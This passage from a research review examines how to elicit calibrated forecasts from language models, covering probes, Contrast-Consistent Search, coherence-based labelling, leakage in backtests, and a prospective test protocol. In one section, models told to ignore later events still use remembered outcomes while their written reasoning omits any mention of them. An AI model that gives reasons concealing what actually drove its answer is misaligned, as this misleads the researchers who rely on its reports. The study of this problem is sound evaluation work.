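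EF-8B's probe may have had no such lead because EF-8B had already trained on the same kind of question, which could have taught it to state what it represented internally. Alternatively, the GLM probes may have learned from the outcomes which kinds of question are easy, something EF-8B had already learned.

The probe for EF-8B seems to respond to the evidence behind a forecast. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from the prompt one at a time. In 460 cases, removing an article changed EF-8B's stated confidence by more than 0.05. In 107 of those, the written reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated runs, but the probe's output still moved in the same direction as the stated confidence 78.5% of the time.

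None of this shows better-than-human judgment, because the study includes no human forecasts. EF-8B was right on about 90% of questions when the retrieved articles mentioned the correct answer, and on about 30% when they didn't. A probe could therefore do well by detecting when the articles made the answer obvious, which a human reader could also do. The study also doesn't state the models' training cutoffs, so some of the events may not have been new to every model.

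### Contrast-Consistent Search

A supervised probe can learn the labellers' mistakes if its labels come from people. Collin Burns and three co-authors proposed a way to train a probe without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

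1. The researchers turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, one answering Yes and the other No.
2. They run the model on both statements and record its activations.
3. They subtract the average activations of all the Yes statements from each Yes statement, and do the same for the No statements. This is meant to stop the probe from simply detecting which answer the statement contains.
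4. A probe gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for the Yes statement and p⁻ for the No statement.
5. They adjust the probe to minimize this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when either probability is 0, so it rewards confidence. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) explains that this term discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, which would be perfectly consistent. In the original experiments, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly.

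Rewarding confidence is reasonable when a question has a known answer, but the right answer to a forecasting question may be a probability of 0.6. If the probabilities for Yes and No add up to 1, the CCS loss is the square of the smaller one, so a forecast of 0.6 for Yes and 0.4 for No has a loss of 0.16. The table compares this loss with the expected Brier score when the right probability is 0.6.

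| Yes | No | CCS loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

A forecast gets the best expected Brier score when its probability is correct, but the CCS loss is lowest when the probe is certain, whichever answer it favors. If the confidence term were removed, a probe could again get a perfect loss by giving 0.5 for every question. A possible compromise is to train the CCS probe on settled facts, apply it to forecasting questions, and use the outcomes of some earlier questions to convert its outputs into calibrated probabilities. This would work only if the model represents a likely event in much the same way as a true statement. No published study appears to have run CCS on forecasting questions.

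CCS needs a few known outcomes to determine which end of its scale means true, because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ throughout leaves the loss unchanged. In the original evaluation, Burns and his co-authors used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test set.

A bigger difficulty is that consistency doesn't identify truth. A probe that answers Yes with certainty to every question that mentions Europe, and No with certainty to every other question, has a CCS loss of zero. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* calls anything "truth-like" if it gives a statement and its negation probabilities of p and 1 − p, which is a much weaker condition than being true. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) warns that once the difference between Yes and No statements is removed, the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge.

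A probe trained on forecasting questions might detect whether an event would break with the status quo instead of whether it will happen. If most such events don't happen, the probe would look accurate even if it had no information about which ones will. Anthropic has tested probes and other elicitation methods on prominent features unrelated to truth, unbalanced data and impossible tasks. A forecasting dataset could have all three problems, since No outcomes may far outnumber Yes outcomes and some events can't be predicted from any available evidence.

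### Existing beliefs or a new task definition

Burns also discussed CCS in a 2022 post for AI safety researchers, where a commenter questioned what the comparison with supervised probes meant. CCS had closed about half the gap between asking a model directly and training a supervised probe. If the supervised probe recovered the model's honest answers, CCS had missed much of the information in the model. But the supervised probe had probably also learned from the labels how the dataset defined the task, in which case it was unclear how much CCS had missed.

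Burns replied that he was surprised that unlabelled activations could compete with direct questions at all. He agreed that the results were little evidence of how future models would represent answers beyond human ability. The commenter thought this was the main issue, because if a model represents truth so simply that a linear probe can read it, honest answers are much simpler to learn than answers calculated to look true, and supervised training should find them too. Burns put the chance that models will represent truth this accessibly, or that developers could easily make them do so, at about 75% to 80%. The commenter thought it was better than even, at least for some time past human level.

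In forecasting, the task definition includes how often questions resolve Yes and how strictly their criteria apply. A model might expect a rocket to explode soon after launch and answer No, when the criteria count any launch that clears the pad. A probe trained on outcomes could learn this convention and score better without reading any new belief about the rocket. Several controls would help to separate the two explanations:

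| Control | Expected result if the probe reads an existing forecast | Expected result if the labels teach it the task |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model the criteria, the base rate and some resolved examples before asking for a probability | The probe still beats the stated probability | The stated probability catches up |
| Train the probe on some topics and test it on others with different base rates | It still separates likely events from unlikely ones | Its advantage shrinks or disappears |
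| Train the probe on known facts and test it on forecasts | It still separates likely events from unlikely ones | It does little better than chance |
| Train an identical probe on a much weaker model | The weaker model's probe does much worse | The two probes do about equally well |

No single control is decisive. A probe trained on facts could fail on forecasts because the model represents the two differently, even if the model has good forecasts. Sarfati and colleagues found that probes trained on shuffled labels scored near chance. This helps rule out errors in the set-up, but shuffling removes the task definition along with everything else in the labels, so it can't show which part the real probe used.

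### Separating the model's belief from human simulation

Burns thought a powerful model might represent both what it believes and what a person would say, and that CCS could find either. He suggested searching for every truth-like feature, for example by finding one and then looking for another that is uncorrelated with it. He proposed telling the two apart with questions that the model can answer but no person can. On these questions, the feature for human opinion should give probabilities near 50%, while the feature for the model's belief should give probabilities near 0% or 100%.

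This might work for a question about whether a complicated program contains a flaw, but neither expectation holds in forecasting. People know a good deal about most questions, as the Brier scores of human crowds show. A good model is often unsure, because the available evidence leaves the outcome open.

Suppose people give a bill a 90% chance of passing, but the evidence supports only 60%, and the model represents both numbers. Burns's test selects the more confident candidate, the one further from 50%, so it would select 90% as the model's belief. Anyone relying on the test would then mistake human overconfidence for superior knowledge.

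Forecasting offers a better test because researchers can obtain both the human forecasts and the outcomes. They can identify the human candidate by checking which of the two features is closer to real human forecasts from the same date. Before any questions resolve, they list the ones on which the two candidates differ by at least a set amount, such as 0.20. They then score both candidates on these questions once the outcomes are known.

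The expected difference between the candidates' Brier scores follows the same formula as an improvement on a market price, with the human candidate in place of the price. For the bill, it is (0.90 − 0.60)² − (0.60 − 0.60)² = 0.09. The difference is always zero on questions where the candidates agree, so if they disagree in this way on one question in ten, the expected difference averages 0.009 over the whole set.

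Researchers should pick the best candidate on one set of questions and confirm the result on another, particularly if they have many candidates. Burns expected only a few truth-like features, but another commenter gave an example with an enormous number. In it, a model stores 100 unrelated facts, each along its own dimension. A probe can read each fact correctly or reversed and still be perfectly consistent, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ truth-like features. Real models may have far fewer, but with even a few hundred candidates, some would beat the human one by luck.

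The winning candidate could also be a simulation of a superforecaster, so its forecasts still have to beat the best human ones. Researchers would have no outcomes to help them choose a feature for claims that never resolve, so they would have to choose one using forecasting questions and assume that it also tracks the truth about code. That assumption is a form of Premise 5.

### Internal coherence maximization

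CCS checks answers in pairs. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the label-free method that Wen and colleagues tried on blog posts and poems, looks for a whole set of labels that fit together. It gives each set a score:

U = α × Σ log P(label of example i | example i and all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest. The constant α sets how much this counts relative to contradictions, such as two different answers to the same mathematics problem both having the label "true". Without the second term, labelling everything "true" could score well, since every label would then be easy to predict. The search works as follows:

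1. The algorithm gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and resolves any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, favouring unlabelled ones that have a logical connection to those already labelled. It can also return to an earlier example and correct its label.
3. The model sees the other labelled examples and chooses the label it considers most likely.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, the algorithm tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
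5. If the new set of labels has a higher score, the algorithm keeps it. If the score falls by d, the algorithm keeps it with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on. A fall of 1 has a 37% chance of acceptance when T is 1, and about 0.005% when T is 0.1.
6. After many rounds, the researchers train the model on the labels it has produced.

Accepting some worse labels early on helps the search escape a poor start. Wen and colleagues found that the search often got stuck when it started with random labels for every example, while starting with no labels gave the model too little context to understand the task.

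ICM matched training on correct answers in tests of common misconceptions and grade-school mathematics. On judgments of which chat reply was better, it beat training on crowdsourced human labels. The experiment on bloggers' gender is more relevant here because the model was well above human level. The human labels used for prompting were only 53.8% accurate but perfectly consistent with one another, so a check for contradictions would not have found any of their mistakes.

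This result is also some evidence against human simulation. If the model had labelled the posts as a typical reader would, it should have been no more accurate than people. The author's actual gender seems to have been the concept that made its labels most consistent with one another. In the poem experiment, by contrast, the intended concept was not salient to the model as a standard of quality.

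ICM's success at forecasting would depend on whether the model's most salient concept is what will happen or what people expect to happen. News text contains a lot of both. No published study appears to have applied ICM to forecasting questions, so there is no evidence about which concept it would find.

ICM could also make a model overconfident. Suppose a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election, and gives the party's leader a 90% chance of becoming prime minister if the party wins and a 10% chance otherwise. Answering Yes to both "Will the party win?" and "Will its leader become prime minister?" then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Answering No to both also has a probability of 0.45, and each mixed pair has 0.05. ICM would avoid the mixed pairs, but the other two would score equally. Training the model on either of them could make it confident about an election result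 to which it had given a 50% chance.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically where ICM's apparent supervision comes from. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability, which the model computes by predicting each answer from the ones before it. Yes to both election questions, for example, is nine times as probable as a mixed pair, and so more coherent. Maximizing coherence is equivalent to preferring the answers with the shortest description under the model, so the supervision comes from what the model learned in its original training.

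They prove that, among methods that prefer short descriptions, the highest guaranteed minimum accuracy comes from using the best available approximation to the process that produces the correct answers. They argue that for language tasks, this approximation is the pretrained model. The guarantee assumes that researchers also have some correct labels, and it doesn't directly cover ICM, which predicts each answer from all the others rather than only from earlier ones. The researchers did not compare their approach experimentally with other kinds of regularization. The theory does explain why coherence can't determine the result in the election example, where nothing in the model's earlier training favours either outcome.

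Their own algorithm might handle uncertainty better. It repeatedly picks a question and samples a new answer from the model's probabilities, given its current answers to all the other questions. Researchers could run it without any extra preference for coherent sets and count how often each answer appears. In the election example, the party would win in about half of the samples, so the forecast would be 0.5, and the answers to the two questions would usually match. This would turn a labelling method into a forecasting method, though it would still need to be tested on real events.

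### Stated probabilities and inferred beliefs

Asking a model for a probability is much simpler than searching its activations, and with the strongest models the stated probability captures most of what their other answers reveal. Smolin and Wilder also found that, once they had inferred a capable model's belief, its individual answers usually added little information about the true state of the case. Asking the same question in many ways may therefore add little accuracy, although only one of the three areas they studied, predicting the results of social science experiments, resembles forecasting.

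Some people reveal their beliefs more honestly through bets than through words, so a researcher might try offering bets to a model. Smolin and Wilder gave models equivalent instructions in three forms. In one example, the first form told the model to act if the probability was above one third, the second said that missing an event was twice as bad as a false alarm, and the third offered a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. All three imply a threshold of one third. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would accept the bet, but the strongest models showed almost no such difference. Bets are therefore unlikely to draw a different forecast out of a strong model. With a weak model, a researcher might mistake an effect of the wording for a hidden belief.

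Researchers can also compute a forecast from the probabilities that a model gives to the different numbers it might write. If it has a 70% chance of writing "60%" and a 30% chance of writing "80%", the forecast is the weighted average, 66%. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) describes a system built around this average and reports a Brier score of 0.186, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o alone. But the system also searched for trends and news, and Soru and Marshall corrected its forecasts using half of the resolved questions. They had only 72 test forecasts and didn't test the averaging separately, so the result is weak evidence about whether the averaging helped.

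To compare the methods directly, researchers would record the stated probability, the weighted average and the probe's forecast for the same questions before any of the questions resolve. They should apply the same kind of calibration correction to all three, fitted to the same earlier outcomes. Otherwise, a probe trained on outcomes could score best merely because it is better calibrated. They would then compare all three with the best human forecasts from the same date. For a model like EF-8B, this correction might remove most of the probe's advantage, because the probe separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the stated confidence did. GLM-4.5-Air would be a more promising model to test.

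## Leakage: how the answer can reach the model early

Comparing a probe with a stated probability, or a student with the people who labelled its examples, is informative only if the model doesn't already know the outcomes. Leakage is any route by which information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. It mainly affects backtests, because their outcomes are already public and researchers have to keep them from the model.

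A few leaked answers can matter a lot because the differences between forecasters are small. On ForecastBench, where 0 is a perfect score, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081, a gap of only 0.020. Those forecasts were prospective, but the numbers give a sense of scale. If a model would score 0.101 in a backtest without leaks, but knows the outcomes of a random 5% of the questions and scores 0 on them, its mean falls to 0.95 × 0.101 = 0.096. That improvement of about 0.005 is a quarter of the gap, and knowing 20% of the outcomes would close it. Leaks on hard questions have a larger effect. If the model would otherwise have scored 0.25 on the leaked 5%, its mean improves by 0.0125.

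Leakage can raise or lower the performance gap recovered (PGR). Suppose people score 0.150, the ceiling is 0.130, and the student has only learned to simulate people, so its true PGR is zero. If the student and the ceiling copy both know 5% of the outcomes and use them, they score 0.1425 and 0.1235, and the PGR appears to be 0.28. But training on human forecasts might teach a student to ignore outcomes it knows, so that only the ceiling improves. A student that had closed half the gap, with a score of 0.140, would then have a PGR of 0.38 instead of 0.5.

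### Training cutoffs, fine-tuning data and system prompts

Developers publish a training cutoff to warn users that a model's answers about later events may be unreliable. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers don't intend the date as a guarantee to researchers that the training data contains nothing later. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o has a stated cutoff of October 2023 and normally answers that it has no information about later events. Paleka and colleagues changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, to say that its cutoff was November 2023. The model then correctly answered that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met in San Francisco on November 15th. This may not be leakage, because in October newspapers were already discussing a meeting, and the model could have guessed the date.

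The stated cutoff may also apply only to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers then fine-tune the model on newer material, such as users' preferences between replies, which can contain traces of later events. System prompts can reveal much more. The one in Anthropic's Claude app reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had been inaugurated on January 20th, 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Anyone who used the app to backtest questions about American politics in 2025 would have given the model one of the most useful facts for answering them.

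The safest remedy is to use only events from after the model's release, since most developers don't change a version's weights after that. Researchers should also write the system prompt themselves. Paleka and colleagues suggest that a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff might be enough in practice. Both date restrictions reduce the number of usable questions, and this problem is getting worse because developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them sooner.

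### Search results from after the forecast date

Most forecasting systems search for news. In a backtest, researchers usually set the search engine's date filter to exclude anything published after the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese organization Nihon Hidankyo with the filter set to January through September 2024. One result was dated January 14th but mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

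El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches return pages containing later information. They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions, set the search filter to the day each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model then graded each page for information from after that day.

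| Worst leak among a question's pages | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Directly reveals the answer | 41% of questions | 55% of questions |
| Gives at least strong evidence | 71% of questions | 81% of questions |

They found four causes:

- **Updated pages.** One question from November 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database from 2017 whose owners had kept adding launches until 2023.
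- **Links to newer articles.** For the same question, the filter returned an article from 2016. The article itself was harmless, but a sidebar mentioned a launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that claimed its last update was in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Telling omissions.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggested the answer to a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

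To measure the effect on forecasts, the researchers gave the model GPT-OSS-120B different groups of pages for 93 questions from 2025. It scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained strong or direct leaks (lower is better), so nearly all the apparent benefit of search in this experiment came from leakage. The gap between clean and leaked pages exaggerates the harm to an ordinary backtest, because all 93 questions had a page that revealed the answer and the model didn't have to pick the leaked pages out from the rest. The same model graded the pages for leaks and made the forecasts, so it may have missed leaks that it could not use. Its grades matched those of human annotators exactly on 76% of a sample.

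A search engine can also leak information through the order of its results, even if every page has the right date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently in the results. Few people outside the city had reason to search for it before the Covid-19 pandemic, so a model that saw these results could infer that the institute would become important. Researchers can avoid this by ranking pages with simple keyword matching or an older model, though the results will probably be less relevant.

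A second model can filter out pages that contain later information, but some leaks will get through, and the filter can introduce bias. For example, an article may have pointed towards the wrong answer before its publisher updated it. If the filter removes the updated article, the model doesn't receive the misleading evidence that human forecasters had to deal with.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) combined four defences: a date filter, a model that looks for leaks, limits on the dates that data tools can return, and a block on the websites used to resolve the questions. A second model still flagged 1.5% of the remaining search results. The share of questions affected can be much higher, because a forecaster may read many results for each question. If it reads 20 and flags occur independently, it will meet at least one flagged result on about 26% of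 questions, though many flagged results may not reveal anything useful.

*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a forecasting benchmark from researchers at Google and the University of Virginia, reports a similar audit by 47 human specialists. An AI agent searches for relevant news, and the benchmark keeps an item only if two other models agree that it is true and agree on when it became public. The specialists examined 500 items and found information from the future in 43 (8.6%) without this check and in 8 (1.6%) with it. Five of those eight were off by a single day, which makes little difference to a forecast three or seven days ahead. Even with the check, 19% of the items had the wrong date, but few of these errors let in information from the future.

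### Questions that give away their answers

In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. Paleka and colleagues imagine using this question in a backtest in 2025. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the answer is already known in 2025, it must be No. A model that realizes it is in a backtest can work this out without knowing anything about her health.

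The same problem occurs when an event happens before the question's deadline. Halawi and colleagues' test questions had all resolved by January 2024, and one was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Nobody could have confirmed a No until 2036, so the answer had to be Yes. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset and at least 10% of those in PROPHET, a 2025 dataset. They didn't show that any model had exploited it. Researchers can avoid the flaw by using only questions for which they could have confirmed either answer by the time of the test.

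Questions written from later news have a different flaw, because news articles mostly report things that happened. Dai, Teehan and Ren used a language model to turn daily news into questions that could supposedly have been asked beforehand. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this before the event, so the level of detail suggests that the answer is Yes. News also leaves things out. Reporters write little about a company after it closes, so questions based on news will rarely include any about the revenue of a company that no longer exists.

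To measure how much the wording gives away, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer such questions without any documents. DeBERTa was too old to know about the events and too weak to forecast them, yet it was right more than 80% of the time on Dai and colleagues' yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy reached 80% on their four-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%, and fell to 55% on new four-choice questions that Paleka and colleagues generated with a better model and better prompts. It did much worse on yes-or-no questions written by people, scoring 55% on Metaculus and 59% on Manifold.

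One partial remedy is to pair each question with a slightly altered version that has the opposite answer. Dai and colleagues did this, but Paleka and colleagues subjectively estimated that over 90% of the questions were still too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. A weak classifier is a useful check on any new dataset, because if it scores well, a model could also do well without forecasting.

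In an elicitation test, these clues would mostly raise the ceiling. A model trained on outcomes can learn that when a question describes an oddly specific event, the event tends to happen, while a student trained on human forecasts will learn this only if the forecasters noticed it. Part of the gap between people and the ceiling would then come from skill at recognizing how the questions were written, but it would look like untapped judgment about events.

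A question can hint at its answer even when the event happened after every model's cutoff. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested models on a Middle East conflict that escalated in late February 2026, after the models' training had ended. They gave the models only the news available at each of 11 moments and asked 42 questions whose answers they could later check. But they chose the moments and the questions after the conflict had begun, partly by asking people in the region which events they remembered most vividly. The questions may therefore have hinted at outcomes that the models could not have learned in training.

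### Training questions that reveal the answers to others

The outcomes used to train one copy of a model can also reveal the answers to other questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that learns who won an election and is then asked who will win the primaries. The winner of the election must have won a primary, so the model can answer without forecasting.

Putting the training questions in date order prevents this, but then the model only practices forecasting a short time ahead, because by the time it reaches a question about June, it has learned what happened in May. Paleka and colleagues describe no complete solution, but they suggest looking for a way to penalize memorization, so that the model learns how to forecast without learning what happened.

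The weak-label experiment avoids the most direct giveaways, because its test events all come after the training material. But the ceiling copy has learned who won last month's election, and the student may not have. That information would help the ceiling copy on a question about next month's budget, which is another reason to give both copies the same summary of recent news.

### The 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting

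In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the bot used GPT-4o to search for articles, weigh the arguments for and against an event, and estimate its probability. The researchers tested it on 177 Metaculus questions about events after GPT-4o's stated cutoff of October 2023 and limited its search to articles from before a certain date. The bot was right on 87.7% of the questions and the Metaculus crowd on 87.0%. The researchers argued that crowds are mostly superhuman, so a bot that matches them is also superhuman.

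Those percentages differ by about one question out of 177. Forecasts of 51% and 99% also count as equally right, so the percentages are a poor measure of the quality of the probabilities. The test relied on a stated cutoff and date-restricted search, two of the least reliable protections against leakage. Danny Halawi, who had led the earlier work on forecasting with language models, publicly questioned GPT-4o's cutoff in connection with the claim. Phan and colleagues filtered out articles that obviously contained later information, but such filters miss some leaks.

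Within days, the company FutureSearch published *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, which criticized this and three similar papers for presenting their results in misleading ways. FutureSearch disclosed a conflict of interest, since it builds forecasting systems and a simple bot with superhuman accuracy would make much of its work obsolete. Other critics complained that the bot's technical report was only four pages long and left out most of what a reader would need to check the claim.

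Paleka and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that leakage inflated any published score. The bot's lead was small enough that one or two leaked answers could have produced it, and the published details did not rule this out. In Metaculus' prospective tournament that same quarter, a team of the best bots did significantly worse than the Pro Forecasters. This doesn't refute the claim, because the Pros are stronger opponents than an ordinary crowd and the questions were different.

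### Telling a model to forget

Because so few events have resolved since the newest models were trained, some researchers use older events and tell the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this approach with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions, of which 201 had resolved before every model's training cutoff and 276 after every cutoff. They told the models to use only information available before January 1st, 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models' scores on the two groups should have been similar.

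The instruction removed only 48% of the difference in Brier score between the groups. The share ranged from 33% on political questions to 91% on business questions. The researchers suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder for models to suppress. The weak effect on politics is a particular problem for elicitation tests, since political questions are among those that depend most on judgment.

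Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reveal the leakage either. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning and told the models to respect the cutoff, over 98% of the answers contained no reference to later events. Models trained specifically to reason mentioned later events slightly less often than the others, but their Brier scores differed more between old and new events (0.097 against 0.067). A model can apparently use a remembered outcome to choose its forecast and then give reasons that don't mention it.

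To check whether the newer questions were simply harder, the researchers compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, with a stated cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204 (lower is better), while DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training continued for longer, scored 0.136. On questions that neither could have seen, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1, with 0.23 against 0.21. This is good evidence that DeepSeek remembered some of the outcomes, although it comes from only one pair of models. The researchers give DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, so these dates are approximate.

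### Scores before and after the cutoff

Recall can also make large models look like better forecasters than they are. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* compares the average forecast of ten large commercial models with that of five small ones, none of which could search the web. The small models' Brier score was 35.8% worse on the full set of 208 questions, but only 8.9% worse on the 94 that resolved after every model's cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions that resolved before its cutoff and 44% of the later ones. Tan and colleagues found that models did 147% better at predicting the direction of share prices in periods covered by their training data.

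Other researchers have found little difference. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without any search results. They left out events from the first half of 2025 as a buffer between the older and newer questions. Three of the six models allow a clean comparison:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Brier score, resolved by end of 2024 | Brier score, resolved from June 30th, 2025 |
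|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | October 2023 | 0.264 | 0.234 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | October 2023 | 0.231 | 0.210 |

Only Claude Opus 4.1 could have seen the outcomes of most of the older questions during training, but it did better on the newer ones. Both Qwen models improved by a similar amount, so the newer questions were probably easier. Given that, Claude Opus 4.1 shows no sign of having benefited from recall. The other three Claude models are less informative because their cutoffs fall between July 2025 and January 2026, so they may have seen some of the newer outcomes as well.

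*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also found only modest differences in a test based on 4,760 scientific advances. On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would occur, GPT-5.4 was right about half the time, both for advances before its training cutoff and for those after it. The older results may have been in its training data, but it evidently couldn't recall them well enough to answer.

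These findings are compatible if models memorize famous events much better than obscure ones. The outcome of a Polymarket question about a cryptocurrency's price on a certain day, or of a question about a narrow result in pharmacology, gets less coverage than the outcome of an election. Researchers therefore can't borrow an estimate of leakage from another dataset, but they can measure it on their own questions by including an older model that could not have seen any of the outcomes. The Qwen models happened to serve this purpose here. If a newer model's advantage over the older one shrinks sharply at the newer model's cutoff, the newer model had probably memorized outcomes.

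### Frozen document collections

Saving web pages before the events happen is more reliable than filtering them by date. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) did this for several hundred questions, each with tens of thousands of saved pages. Its successor, Bench to the Future 2, has 1,417 questions and 15 million documents. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports that this newer benchmark can detect a difference in Brier score of 0.004. Leakage matters more at that precision, because leaked answers to 5% of the questions could produce a difference of 0.005 that looked real.

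Saved pages can't change after the event, which rules out updates and new sidebars. But the benchmark's first version still ranked them with a live Google search, as El Lahib and colleagues note, so the order of the results could reflect later knowledge. Freezing the pages also doesn't help if the model learned the outcomes in training. Each new generation of models therefore needs newer questions, and FutureSearch, which makes the benchmark, has released a third edition with 2,386 questions. FutureSearch's own agent has the best score on it, so an independent group should repeat the comparison.

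The main drawback of a fixed collection is its limited coverage. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) and *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) both object that an agent can research only what the benchmark's creators chose to collect. Both projects instead give agents live web search and filter out later material, which brings back some of the risk of leakage. Limited coverage matters less for an elicitation test, because people and models need the same evidence anyway and a fixed collection makes that easy to arrange.

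*FutureSim* (2026) releases part of a frozen collection of news articles gradually, so that agents can update their forecasts as news comes in, as they would in real life. Agents can search about 7.1 million articles from the start, and another 244,000 arrive over 88 simulated days in early 2026. The developers chose saved articles after finding problems with the date filter of a commercial search service. They also blocked agents from accessing the web or opening files dated after the simulated day.

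### A protocol for a prospective test

A prospective test avoids most of these problems because the outcomes don't exist when the model makes its forecasts. For the experiment with weak labels, it could work as follows:

1. The researchers finish training the student and the ceiling copy, fit any probes, and save the weights, system prompts and code. They make no changes after this point.
2. They then write the test questions by a fixed procedure, for example from calendars of votes, court hearings and data releases. Each question has a closing date by which either answer can be confirmed. Someone searches for the answer to each question and removes any that are already settled.
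3. On the forecast date, they save a collection of documents, remove any crowd forecasts and market prices, and give the same collection to the people and to every copy of the model. Nobody has access to the web.
4. They record all the forecasts, along with the scoring rule and the planned comparisons. They publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. This proves when they made the forecasts without revealing them.
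5. They wait until every closing date has passed before scoring anything. An event that happens can resolve its question at once, while a No usually has to wait for the deadline, so early scores would include too many Yes answers.
6. Someone who hasn't seen the forecasts resolves the questions.

| Route | Effect of the protocol |
|---|---|
| Inexact cutoffs, later fine-tuning and system prompts | Closed, because the researchers save the models before the events |
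| Misdated pages and rankings based on later knowledge | Closed, because they save the documents before the events |
| Questions whose presence gives away the answer | Closed, if they score every question after its closing date |
| Questions written from later news | Closed for the test questions, but not for the training questions |
| Training questions that reveal other answers | Partly closed, because the copies may still have learned different background news |
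| Outcomes that are fixed but not yet widely known | Open |

Finally, the answer can leak because an event can be decided before its question resolves. A statistics office may have calculated last month's inflation rate a week before publishing it, or a local newspaper may have reported a resignation that the person checking the questions missed. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking about events that will be decided after the forecast date, not just announced after it.

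Clues in the training questions can still distort the ceiling. If the ceiling model trains on questions written from later news, it may learn that oddly specific events tend to happen. The test questions don't have this pattern, so learning it will make the model's forecasts worse, and a ceiling that is too weak makes the PGR too high. The training questions should therefore come from the same kind of procedure as the test questions, or from a platform where people wrote them before the events.

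The protocol doesn't prevent a model from reproducing crowd forecasts it remembers from training, and it can't remove correlated outcomes or errors in resolution. It is also slow: a live score can arrive months after a developer has to decide which version to use, so FutureSearch tests its own systems on past events. Researchers can do the same while they develop an elicitation method, using a frozen collection and an older model to check for recall. Paleka and colleagues recommend live evaluation for the final system or research claim.

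## Short horizons: which questions resolve in time

A prospective test can't finish before its last question closes. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe a fairly quick test in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. It took 117 days in total, with a longest forecasting horizon of 71 days. They began generating the 1,499 questions on September 27th, 2025, and started gathering evidence for the forecasts on October 21st. The latest closing date was December 31st, and they finished resolving the questions on January 22nd, 2026.

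Google released Gemini 3 Pro during the test. Bosse and colleagues had saved their web research for each question, so they gave the new model the research GPT-5 had done in October and put the October date in its prompt. It scored 0.134, the best result in the test, compared with 0.149 for GPT-5. Saving the research makes it possible to test models released later, but their scores are reliable only if their training data ends before the date in the prompt.

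### From training cutoff to score

An elicitation test takes longer because the researchers also have to train models. Suppose a developer releases a model 150 days after its training cutoff. The researchers then need 60 days to train the student and the ceiling copy and write the questions, and 20 days at the end to resolve and score them.

| Longest horizon | Forecasts recorded | Last question closes | Scores ready | Time from cutoff to scores |
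|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Day 60 after release | Day 90 | Day 110 | 260 days |
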